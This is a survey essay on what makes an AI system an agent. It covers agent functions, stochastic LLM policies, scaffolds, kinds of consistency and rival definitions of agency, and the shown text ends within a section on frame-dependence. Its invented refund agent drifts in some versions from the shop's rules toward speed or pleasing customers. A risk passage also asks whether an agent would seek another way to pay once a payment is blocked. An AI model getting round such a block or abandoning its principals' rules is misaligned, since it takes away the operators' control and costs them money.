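# Criteria for Agency in AI Systems and the Role of Consistent Mapping from Perception to Action

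## Agents, policies and four meanings of consistency

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers apply the word to robots, game-playing programs, thermostats and, increasingly, software built on large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Some researchers count any system that can sense and act, while others also require goals, the capacity to adapt, or an identity that lasts over time.

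One proposed requirement for agency is consistency between perception and action, so that the same input leads to the same action. This requirement is hard to apply to language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. For example, a customer-service agent that reads refund requests, looks up orders and issues or refuses refunds might refund a kettle on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, even though the request and order record are identical. Whether that makes it a poor agent or not an agent at all depends partly on what "the same input" and "the same action" mean. The textbook account of agents defines both phrases precisely.

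### The agent function

In *Intelligent Agents*, chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2010) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They call the input at a single moment a "percept"; "observation" means the same. An agent's choice can depend on everything it has perceived so far, so the agent function, which fully describes its behaviour, maps sequences of percepts to actions. Lecture slides also titled *Intelligent Agents* write this function as f : P∗ → A, where P∗ is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions.

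Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One possible agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square, so [A, Clean] maps to Right and [A, Dirty] maps to Suck.

The agent function describes behaviour from the outside, and very different programs, such as an enormous lookup table and a three-line rule, can implement the same function. For any realistic agent, the table is too large to write down. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries. A table for text would be even larger, since an illustrative vocabulary of 100,000 items gives 10^500 possible inputs that are only 100 items long. Nobody can check such a function entry by entry, so every claim that a system maps inputs to actions consistently rests on a sample.

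The agent function takes the whole history as input, not only the latest observation. Suppose the refund agent pays for the kettle and the customer then sends the same message again. The agent should now refuse. An observer who matched each decision only to the latest message would see one input lead to two different actions, but the two histories differ, and the function still assigns one action to each.

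Russell and Norvig's sequences contain only percepts. Much of the later formal work also records the agent's own actions, so that a history h is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Recording the actions adds information only if the agent randomises, since otherwise anyone who knows the function can work out the earlier actions from the percepts. With this definition of h, the textbook agent function becomes a = f(h).

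### Deterministic and stochastic policies

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions, written π(a|h). A policy is deterministic if it assigns probability 1 to a single action for every history. The equation a = f(h) describes this case, where f(h) is the action with probability 1. Otherwise the policy is stochastic, and a random draw from the distribution determines the action.

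Deterministic and stochastic policies both count as agents in this literature. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines both "deterministic agents" and "stochastic agents", and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". But this is weak evidence against a consistency requirement, because the definitions admit any function from histories to distributions, even one that ignores every observation, and they serve to state learning problems rather than to distinguish agents from other things.

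A system can follow one unchanging policy and still act differently on identical inputs. Suppose that, after a particular history, the refund agent issues the refund with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. Two runs from that history agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that ten runs all end in a refund is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so roughly two in three batches of ten will contain at least one refusal. The agent consistently maps each history to the same probabilities, but not to the same action. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that when an agent randomises, a tester has to try each sequence many times to identify the probability of each action.

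### How a language model agent chooses an action

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) formalises the model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over single tokens. This function has the same form as a stochastic policy, where the text corresponds to the history and the next token corresponds to the action.

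The model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives in this form, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here v is the token in question, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how spread out the probabilities are. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and feeds it back as input for the next step. *N-GRPO* (2026) describes this cycle as the basic mechanism of standard sampling.

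Lowering the temperature (T) makes the software more likely to choose the highest-scoring token. Suppose, again for illustration, that the refund decision is between only two tokens, "refund" and "refuse", and that "refund" scores 2.2 higher. At T = 1, the probability of "refund" is 0.9. It falls to 0.75 at T = 2 and rises to about 0.99 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability approaches 1, and the software takes the most likely token every time.

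To become an agent, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies context, memory and tools and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and the model generates tokens from it. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool request.

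Each new prompt in this loop contains the previous one, so the prompt serves as a written history of observations and actions. It matches h imperfectly, because once a conversation passes a length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model then works from something closer to a summary. The policy of a language model agent therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

A single action normally takes many tokens. The probability that the agent issues a refund is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that the scaffold would execute as that refund, and the probability of each string is the product of its token probabilities. The amount of variation in the agent's text can therefore differ greatly from the amount of variation in its actions. If the most likely token had probability 0.99 at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs would produce the most likely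 string, but nearly all the others might differ only in wording and issue the same refund. A small change in text can also change the action, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. For example, a stray "not" near the beginning may turn a refund into a refusal.

Setting the temperature to zero should produce a deterministic policy, but on commercial servers it often does not. Willison, a software developer, quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, according to which the main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size slightly affects the computed numbers. Some models do not offer the setting, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

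Engineers can also make a random policy repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, with each request. The same request with the same seed then gives the same output even at temperatures above zero, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The probabilities π(a|h) do not change. Whether the agent is now deterministic depends on whether the seed and the sampler count as parts of it.

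### The refund agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents of this sort in a simulated shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It gives language models 15 tools and a written store policy. Under the policy, a customer must confirm a return before the agent records it, and each delivered order allows only one return or exchange. The refund agent is a simpler version of these agents. Its instructions contain the store's rules, including a 30-day limit on returns. One run might proceed as follows (all details are illustrative).

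| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund on a kettle and gives the order number | Look up the order |
| 2 | The record shows a kettle for €40, delivered 12 days ago, no earlier return | Ask the customer to confirm a refund to the original card |
| 3 | The customer confirms | Issue a refund of €40 |
| 4 | The database lists the order as refunded | Tell the customer that the payment is on its way |

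This sequence is the trajectory of the run. When the agent reaches the third action, its history consists of three observations and two actions, and its policy assigns a probability to each possible next action: pay, refuse, ask another question, or hand the case to a human employee.

Other trajectories could have reached the same end. Yao and colleagues allow for this by scoring only the final state of the database and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The number of records the agent consulted, for example, does not affect the score.

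### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can describe the refund agent in four different ways, each a matter of degree.

| Kind | What a tester compares | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Runs with identical inputs | The actions |
| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as phrasing | The actions, or their probabilities if the policy is stochastic |
| Goal stability | Early and late stretches of a long task, or separate sessions | The goal the agent pursues |
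| Outcome consistency | Repeated runs of one task | The end result, whatever the path |

An agent can have any one of these and lack the other three. Four invented versions of the refund agent make this concrete.

A version with repeatability alone runs on a fixed seed, on servers that remove numerical variation, so identical histories always produce identical actions. It refunds customers who want to "send back" a kettle but refuses those who want to "return" one. In a session of forty requests, it switches around the thirtieth from applying the store's rules to closing cases as fast as possible. The switch happens at the same request every time the session is replayed, so this version has repeatability without goal stability. It would also have outcome consistency if every message and database reply were identical across runs. But a task usually fixes the customer's situation and leaves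 the phrasing open, as in *τ-bench*, so this version's results vary.

Another version gives every phrasing of the kettle request the same probabilities, 0.6 for a refund and 0.4 for a refusal. It has invariance, though a tester could establish this only by comparing frequencies over many runs of each phrasing. Repeatability and outcome consistency are both poor, because two identical requests lead to different decisions 48% of the time. In a long session, its goal shifts from following the store's rules to speed, and the probabilities shift too, equally for all phrasings.

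An agent can have goal stability even if it is quite incompetent. One version of the agent might try to apply the store's rules from the first request to the fortieth but be bad at counting days. It would sometimes grant and sometimes refuse identical refund requests near the 30-day limit, and it would make more errors when a delivery date was written as 03/09 than as "3 September". If the store added a tool that counts the days, the agent would start using it and base its decisions on the result, with the same goal as before.

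In the last version, every run of the kettle task ends with a €40 refund. Given the same input, some runs find the order by its number and others by the customer's email address. The agent also asks an extra question when the customer's message is curt rather than friendly. In some sessions it aims to apply the rules, but in others, because of notes left in its memory, it aims to please the customer. Both goals favour a refund 12 days after delivery, so the perfect outcome consistency hides the change of goal. A request on day 45 would reveal the change because the two goals would then favour different actions.

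### Which consistency agency is supposed to require

Writers who make consistency a condition of agency mean more than one of these things by it. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that language model agents are not "normal" agents, and they describe identifiability, continuity, persistence and consistency as "necessary preconditions of agency". They appeal to repeatability when they write that theories of agency usually presuppose "consistency over identical conditions", which random sampling makes hard to guarantee. They appeal to invariance when they claim that small perturbations should not dissolve an agent's identity, but slight changes of wording can drastically alter a model's output. They also count agreement between an agent's objectives, actions and intentions as a form of consistency, which is close to goal stability. A related work, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025),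 lists both random fluctuation and sensitivity to wording as threats to "consistency", but does not give the two effects separate names.

Researchers who measure agents make finer distinctions between kinds of consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use one metric for whether an agent succeeds or fails uniformly on repeated attempts, others for whether it takes similar paths, and another for whether it copes with rephrased instructions. They present these as aspects of reliability and do not suggest that a system with low scores is not an agent. A single score can still combine different kinds of consistency. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer is a language model whose wording changes from trial to trial, so a low score for repeated success may reflect poor repeatability, poor invariance or both. *One Success Isn't Reliability*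 (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, states that its attempts are independent random samples, not deterministic reruns, so they provide evidence about the spread of a policy's results.

Failing one kind of consistency does not establish failing another. If the refund agent gives different answers to identical requests, it lacks repeatability, but this shows that it has no stable goal only if a stable goal always produces identical actions. Perrier and Bennett link the two more weakly, saying that random variation makes it difficult for an observer to pick out stable traits, which leaves open whether the agent has a stable goal. Passing a test for one kind of consistency does not establish another kind either. The version with the fixed seed would pass any number of identical reruns of a single kettle request, but none of them would reveal what happens to its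 goal at the thirtieth request.

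## Choosing the properties a system must have

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, so it is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. Some researchers accept that result. Others want a definition that excludes thermostats, but they disagree about what else it should require: that the system maintain its own organisation, that its beliefs and desires cause its actions, or that its way of responding change with use. Still others doubt that a yes-or-no answer is useful and prefer to describe how much agency a system has.

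### Sensing and acting

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) object that Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is too broad. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program senses and acts, so the definition doesn't distinguish agents from other software. They propose that an autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in ways that affect what it senses later.

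A payroll program fails two of these conditions because its payslips do not normally change the data it reads next, and it stops after each run until someone calls it again. A spell checker attached to a word processor typically fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as the writer types might pass. The condition about an agenda is weaker than it sounds, because goals that a designer built in count as the system's own. A thermostat therefore passes, and Franklin and Graesser accept this as the kind of strange result that definitions produce in extreme cases.

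For them, whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. The refund agent qualifies in a shop where it can read and change order records, because refunding the kettle changes the record it reads next. If it could only draft a single reply for an employee to send, it would be much closer to the payroll program.

Wooldridge and Jennings, in a 1995 survey also titled *Intelligent Agents*, describe a "weak notion" of agency with four conditions. The system must operate without direct human intervention and have some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It must communicate with other agents, possibly including humans (social ability), respond in time to changes around it (reactivity), and take the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). An ordinary thermostat fails at least the social ability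 condition. Jennings and Wooldridge later gave a shorter definition, which requires only a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously to meet its design objectives. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, points out that the weak notion is practical to apply because it treats the system as a black box, so an observer does not need to look inside.

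A definition can be too broad, however. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier discusses a definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Sanders, who count any system that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. They acknowledge that this puts a person and an earthquake in the same category. Van Lier objects that the word "agent" then adds nothing to "cause" or "force". Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes earthquakes because they have no agenda, but van Lier requires more than a built-in agenda and defines an agent as a system that things can be "up to". This phrase also needs explaining. Some laboratories use AI to generate hypotheses and a robotic platform to test them, and van Lier leaves open whether such a laboratory acts autonomously or is only unusually highly automated.

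### Self-maintaining organisation

Living things offer one account of what makes an action a system's own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed this account in 2009, and Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply it to language models. It sets three conditions, which its proponents consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
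- **Normativity:** the need to sustain itself determines what is good or bad for the system.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its interaction with the environment and adjusts that interaction according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane and the chemical network that keep it going. Because it has to keep going, sugar is good for it and some other compounds are poisons. By swimming up the sugar gradient, it improves its own situation. The last condition excludes benefits that come from outside. For example, a nurse's care may serve a patient's norms, but it is not the patient's action.

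The account also applies beyond metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a network of habits can sustain itself too, since acting on a habit strengthens it. They also argue that a person's goals can come from the identity these habits form. A machine could in principle be an agent in this way.

They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model does not produce or sustain itself, and nothing it processes after training changes it lastingly. It has no norms of its own because nothing is at stake for it when it answers badly, and because its developers supplied the error measure used to train it. It also reacts to prompts rather than starting interactions, but this failure is only partial because its output becomes part of its next input, and memory, planning and tools allow it to steer more of what follows.

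Some of their evidence applies better to a chatbot than to an agent. They observe that ChatGPT never "realizes" a mistake unless someone prompts it. But when the refund agent enters a wrong order number, the database returns an error, and the agent can correct the number without human help. Their objection about norms still holds, because the shop decides what counts as a mistake and the agent loses nothing by making one.

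The deeper dispute is whether an agent's norms must come from its own self-maintenance. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) do not require life or consciousness for agency. In their model, an agent's actions always depend on its environment, the ways it can act, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They write that single-celled organisms respond according to the dispositions of their kind rather than individual experience, which implies that the bacterium is not an agent. So one theory's standard example of an agent fails the other's test, although both theories exclude the language models their proponents examined.

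### Beliefs, desires and prediction

Someone who reaches for a bicycle performs an action, while someone blown towards it by the wind does not. A common explanation is that the two movements have different causes. On this view, which Barandiaran and Almendros associate with the philosopher Donald Davidson, actions are caused by events of a special kind, such as beliefs, desires and reasons.

By this criterion, the kettle refund is an action if the agent represents the kettle as delivered 12 days ago, aims to follow the shop's rules, and pays because of these two states. A giant lookup table might contain the entry "refund" for the same history and produce the same payment without either state, so an investigator has to examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Under the "strong notion" of agency in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, agents are likewise described or built in terms of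 knowledge, belief and intention. Lind reads this notion as requiring the program to represent these states explicitly. A language model has no component that its developers labelled "belief", so on this reading it would qualify only if researchers could identify such a representation in its internal computations.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider the belief-desire criterion too narrow even for animals. They argue that if acting with intent requires such mental states, most animals are not agents.

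According to Wooldridge and Jennings, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. This way of predicting behaviour, called the intentional stance, avoids the search for inner causes. For example, an observer who assumes that the refund agent believes the delivery record and wants to apply the 30-day limit can predict a refund on day 12 and a refusal on day 45. The attribution is justified if the predictions succeed.

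Almost anything can be described using the intentional stance, which explains a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham gave the example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore propose that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The light switch fails this test, but a computer may pass it even for someone who has its complete technical description, because that description is too unwieldy to use in explaining why a menu opened.

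Under this amendment, whether a system counts as an agent depends on what other descriptions of it an observer has. If an engineer found a ten-line program that reproduced every decision of the refund agent, the intentional description would lose its advantage, and the system would stop counting as an agent even though it had not changed. On the causal view this is absurd, since learning how a system works cannot alter what causes its behaviour. In practice the problem is smaller for language models than for light switches, because nobody has a short mechanical description of a language model.

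Dennett's criterion also requires some consistency, since successful prediction depends on regularity, but it does not require identical actions on every run. If the refund agent follows the rules with probability 0.9 (an illustrative figure), an observer who attributes that goal to it will predict about nine in ten decisions correctly. If the agent refunds or refuses with equal probability whatever the record shows, the observer will be right only about half the time.

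### Rules that change with use

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system's internal rule for turning inputs into outputs changes as a result of what the system does, rather than whether the system has beliefs. They treat this adaptivity as necessary but not sufficient for agency, and they do not endorse a full definition of agency.

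Their framework has three classes. In a Class I system, the output R at time t is the input I multiplied by a factor α, plus random noise ε with an average of zero:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α may drift over time, but the input doesn't cause the drift. The system has no memory, and anyone who knows α can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. The paper's examples include a simple resistor and a Rube Goldberg machine, which passes a push through a long chain of steps.

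In a Class II system, a fixed transformation T (unrelated to temperature) replaces the factor:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T can filter the input or compare it with a threshold, and may lose information in doing so. A rule that grants refunds within 30 days gives the same answer for day 12 and day 20, so nobody can recover the day from the answer. A Class II system may also have memory. Kagan and colleagues' main example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. Its response to a given voltage varies with its history, but the law that connects history, voltage and response stays the same.

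A Class III system adds a second equation, so that the transformation now carries a time index and each output helps to determine the next transformation:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

G is the adaptation rule. Suppose a refund program starts with a 30-day limit and lowers it by one day each time it pays a refund. Three customers in a row ask for refunds on day 29. The first succeeds under the 30-day limit and the second under a 29-day limit. The third fails because the limit is now 28 days. The three inputs are identical and nothing is random, but the action changes because the program's earlier actions changed its rule.

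Kagan and colleagues argue that a fixed rule is not enough for agency, for several reasons. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour, so a criterion should address the mechanism too. Information affects a system with a fixed rule, but never changes how the system treats information. They also argue that systems under purely external rules have less genuine agency than systems whose internal dynamics let them choose among several courses of action. Their thermostat example relies on most people's intuition that a thermostat is not a true agent because it only reacts.

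They add a possible human case of Class II processing. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, and report no sense of agency over these responses. This is weak support for the framework, since the lack of awareness could explain the missing sense of agency just as well as a lack of adaptivity could.

To show that the classes are measurable, Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostatic switch, a memristor, and a memristor with added variables that slowly retune its sensitivity. They fed each device a signal of rising frequency and fitted a straight line to input and output within short, overlapping windows. The slope stayed constant for the thermostat and settled to a constant for the ordinary memristor, but it kept changing for the adaptive one. In a second test, the input switched abruptly between positive and negative, and they measured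 how long the output took to change sign after the input did. The delay was zero for the thermostat and small and fixed for the ordinary memristor, but it grew steadily for the adaptive one.

A changing response does not by itself show that a system is Class III, because the factor α in a Class I system can drift for outside reasons. If a supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the agent may treat the same request differently, but it has not adapted. A tester needs to show that the change came from the system's own activity.

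The classification is also less clear than the equations suggest. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. The line between Classes II and III is a more serious problem. The program with the shrinking limit can be described by one fixed rule: pay if the number of days is at most 30 minus the number of refunds so far. The count of refunds is then ordinary memory, and the program belongs to Class II. Even the adaptive memristor follows fixed equations once its slow variables count as part of its state. The classes therefore seem to depend on which quantities an observer treats as the rule and which as memory, although Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference.

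Under Kagan and colleagues' condition, a system that must always give the same action for the same latest observation cannot be an agent. But a Class III system can still be perfectly repeatable. If someone resets the shrinking limit to 30 and replays the three requests, the system makes the same two payments and one refusal. A single fixed agent function, which maps histories to actions, can describe all of this adaptation. Random choice does not affect the classification, since all three classes include a noise term.

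### A model with frozen weights

Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and in most deployed language model agents they stay frozen during use. The agent's behaviour can still change within a session because the prompt grows. Suppose the refund agent looks up its first order by number and receives an error because the shop has changed its numbering system. It searches by the customer's email address instead, and this works. For the next ten customers, it searches by email straight away. (The case is invented.)

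Kagan and colleagues do not classify language models, and their equations allow two classifications. If the input is the entire prompt, the transformation is the network, which never changes, so the system belongs at most to Class II. If the input is only the newest message, the transformation is the network plus everything already in the prompt. Each output then becomes part of the transformation applied to the next message, as the second equation for Class III requires.

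Their examples do not show which of these answers is right. They place the memristor in Class II because its stored state changes while its law does not. By analogy, a language model's prompt would be the state and its frozen network the law. But they place recurrent neural networks in Class III, and these networks are similar to a language model with a growing prompt because they carry an internal state from one step to the next and usually have fixed weights after training.

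It is more useful to separate remembering a fact from changing a procedure. When the agent refuses a second refund for the same kettle, it may be applying an unchanged rule to an updated record. When it starts searching by email because its earlier searches failed, its own actions have changed how it handles later inputs. This is closer to what Class III is meant to capture. An engineer could test for it by giving the agent the same request after sessions in which searching by number failed and after sessions in which it worked. If the agent behaves differently in the two cases, the engineer can clear the prompt and try again. If the agent then went back to searching by number, that would show that the adaptation was in the prompt and not in the model.

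In that case, the agent adapts only if its boundary includes the scaffold that preserves the prompt. A single call to the model does not adapt under either description. Each token it produces influences the next, but no later message arrives for the changed transformation to process.

### Degrees of agency

Disputes over borderline cases have led some researchers to stop looking for a line. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities that a system can have to different extents:

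1. representing its environment, its own state and its options
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours
4. selecting behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria
5. planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
6. learning from differences between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all of this without external control.

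Each system can then be described by the degree to which it has each capacity, rather than simply classed as an agent or not. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts when dust builds up has these capacities to a low degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. They usually would not call a system that only recognises images an agent, since it takes no action beyond prediction. The game-playing program AlphaZero shows why one capacity can matter to another. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers found that it improved as they removed human input.

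Other researchers choose different dimensions. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reports that Chan and colleagues (2023) use four dimensions, including directness of impact and long-term planning, while Shavit and colleagues (2023) use goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions of agency that are meant to do more than measure intelligence. Preference rigidity is how far a system keeps its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking humans for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail. They suggest training simple classifiers to read each property from the model's internal activity,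 then shifting that activity to raise or lower the property. They have not yet tested the method.

Preference rigidity is a form of consistency that increases agency but isn't required for a system to count as an agent. It seems to conflict with Kagan and colleagues' emphasis on adaptivity, but the two are compatible if one part of the system stays fixed while another changes. For example, the refund agent could keep its preference for following the shop's rules while changing how it searches for orders.

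Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold against the graded approach. They argue that calling something an agent changes how people treat it. People rely on machines, but they trust agents and give them responsibilities. If a language model has only some agent-like qualities, its users should keep fail-safes and check its output. People cannot tell from a profile alone where that change in treatment should occur. But a threshold puts systems just above it and far above it in the same category, which is a poor basis for deciding how much supervision each needs.

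### Minimum requirements for a diluted word

Bent defines agency using both a threshold and degrees, because, Bent argues, "agent" now covers so many systems that researchers cannot compare their results. At one AI conference, the "agents" in one paper were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in another learned tasks such as hide and seek by trial and error. Among companies, Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, whereas LangChain, which makes software for building agents, applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow. Bent warns that benchmarks built on different assumptions measure different things, and that policymakers may adopt definitions that are incomplete or out of date.

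Bent's three minimum requirements are:

- **Environmental impact:** the system's actions change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** the system pursues objectives through planning and action over several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment.
- **State awareness:** the system keeps and updates a representation of its environment, and this representation persists between interactions.

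Systems that meet all three are then rated on five dimensions: environmental interaction, complexity of goals, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent calls the result "agenticness" to avoid claims about agency in the philosophical sense.

Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't meet the minimum requirements. Language models with tools may meet them, depending on how they are built. The refund agent's payment is a lasting change, and its search, confirmation and payment form a multi-step plan. Its state awareness is less certain. If the scaffold deletes the conversation after each customer, only the order database persists, and that could count as either the agent's representation or part of its environment.

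Bent is not entirely consistent about whether an agent must be able to learn. Static expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, do not qualify as agents, partly because they cannot learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements. Yet Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it cannot improve with experience. Until the role of learning is clear, two researchers could apply the same requirements to the same system and disagree about whether it is an agent.

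### Four systems and four purposes

The table applies the criteria to a thermostat, a chess engine that plays whole games with a fixed method of evaluating positions, a chatbot that answers one prompt and stores nothing, and the refund agent. The sources discuss thermostats, chatbots and language models in general. The verdicts on the chess engine and the refund agent come from applying the sources' definitions, and some are open to dispute.

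| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess engine | Single-call chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes, during a game | No | Yes |
| Self-maintaining organisation (Barandiaran and Almendros) | No | No | No | No, but partial interactional asymmetry |
| Beliefs and desires as causes (Davidson) | No | Only if its evaluations count as beliefs | Disputed | Disputed; requires evidence about the mechanism |
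| Intentional stance needed for the simplest description (Dennett, as amended) | No | Yes, for most opponents | Sometimes | Yes, if its decisions are regular enough |
| Adaptive processing (Kagan and colleagues) | No | No | No | Depends on whether the prompt is part of the rule |
| Degrees (Chai and Railton) | Very low | High in planning, low in learning | Some representation, little autonomy | Moderate in planning and autonomy |
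| Minimum requirements (Bent) | No | Doubtful, since its goal is fixed | No | Yes, if its state persists |

Franklin and Graesser's definition and Bent's are the most useful for engineering because their conditions correspond to parts that someone can build and test. A developer can check whether the refund agent has a tool for changing records, sees the results, and remembers them. The developer doesn't need to know whether the agent has norms of its own.

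Legal criteria must give the same result when different people apply them to the same system. Evidence about inner beliefs is hard to obtain, and requiring self-maintenance would exclude every system in the table, including one that pays out money. A threshold such as Bent's, with a clearer rule about learning, could determine which systems a regulation covers, and a system's degree of agency could then determine how strict the regulation is. Boddy and Joseph propose mandatory tests, limits on agency that vary by industry, and insurance premiums that rise with measured agency, but all of these depend on measurements that nobody has validated.

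Moral status, which something has if it matters for its own sake, requires much stronger criteria. Kagan and colleagues note that most accounts of moral status require consciousness, and they regard Class III processing as probably necessary but not sufficient for the capacities that confer moral status. The self-maintenance account is relevant here because it explains how things could go well or badly for a system, which Franklin and Graesser's definition is not meant to explain.

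The graded dimensions are the best fit for assessing risk. If, for example, the refund agent wrongly paid 1,000 claims of €40, the shop would lose €40,000 whether or not beliefs caused the payments. The shop needs to know beforehand how many claims the agent can settle before a human looks at them, and whether it will search for another way to pay when a payment is blocked.

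## Deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins

The refund agent that learns to search by email adapts if its prompt is part of the agent, but not if the prompt is only input. Inspecting the software doesn't settle which description is right. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem is general, and that measuring any system's agency requires first making several choices that the system does not determine. They call these choices a reference frame.

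Abel and colleagues define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They adapt the account of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde to divide agency into four conditions: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They claim that each condition depends on the reference frame.

### Four choices about a thermostat

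An observer could draw a thermostat's boundary around just the box on the wall, which receives a temperature and sends out a signal. The boundary could also include the heater, so that the output is heat, or the resident who turns the dial, so that the system sets its own target. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

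**Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall's movement starts with the ball and its operator. Finding the source of an action requires a causal model, which lists variables and describes how they affect one another. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat doesn't adjust, so it is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

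Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which variables the analyst models. If the analyst leaves out a decision, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions instead. The procedure also uses "mechanism" variables, which determine how ordinary variables respond to their causes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example with a mouse looking for cheese, where the procedure finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables and no agent if it omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. The paper avoids this problem by defining its measure without mechanism variables. A better method can therefore remove some frame-dependence, but an analyst still has to decide which variables to model.

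Any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C.

A working thermostat heats the room below 20°C and stops above it. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always gives the same action for the same temperature. Abel and colleagues make this point about any policy that maps each input to one action.

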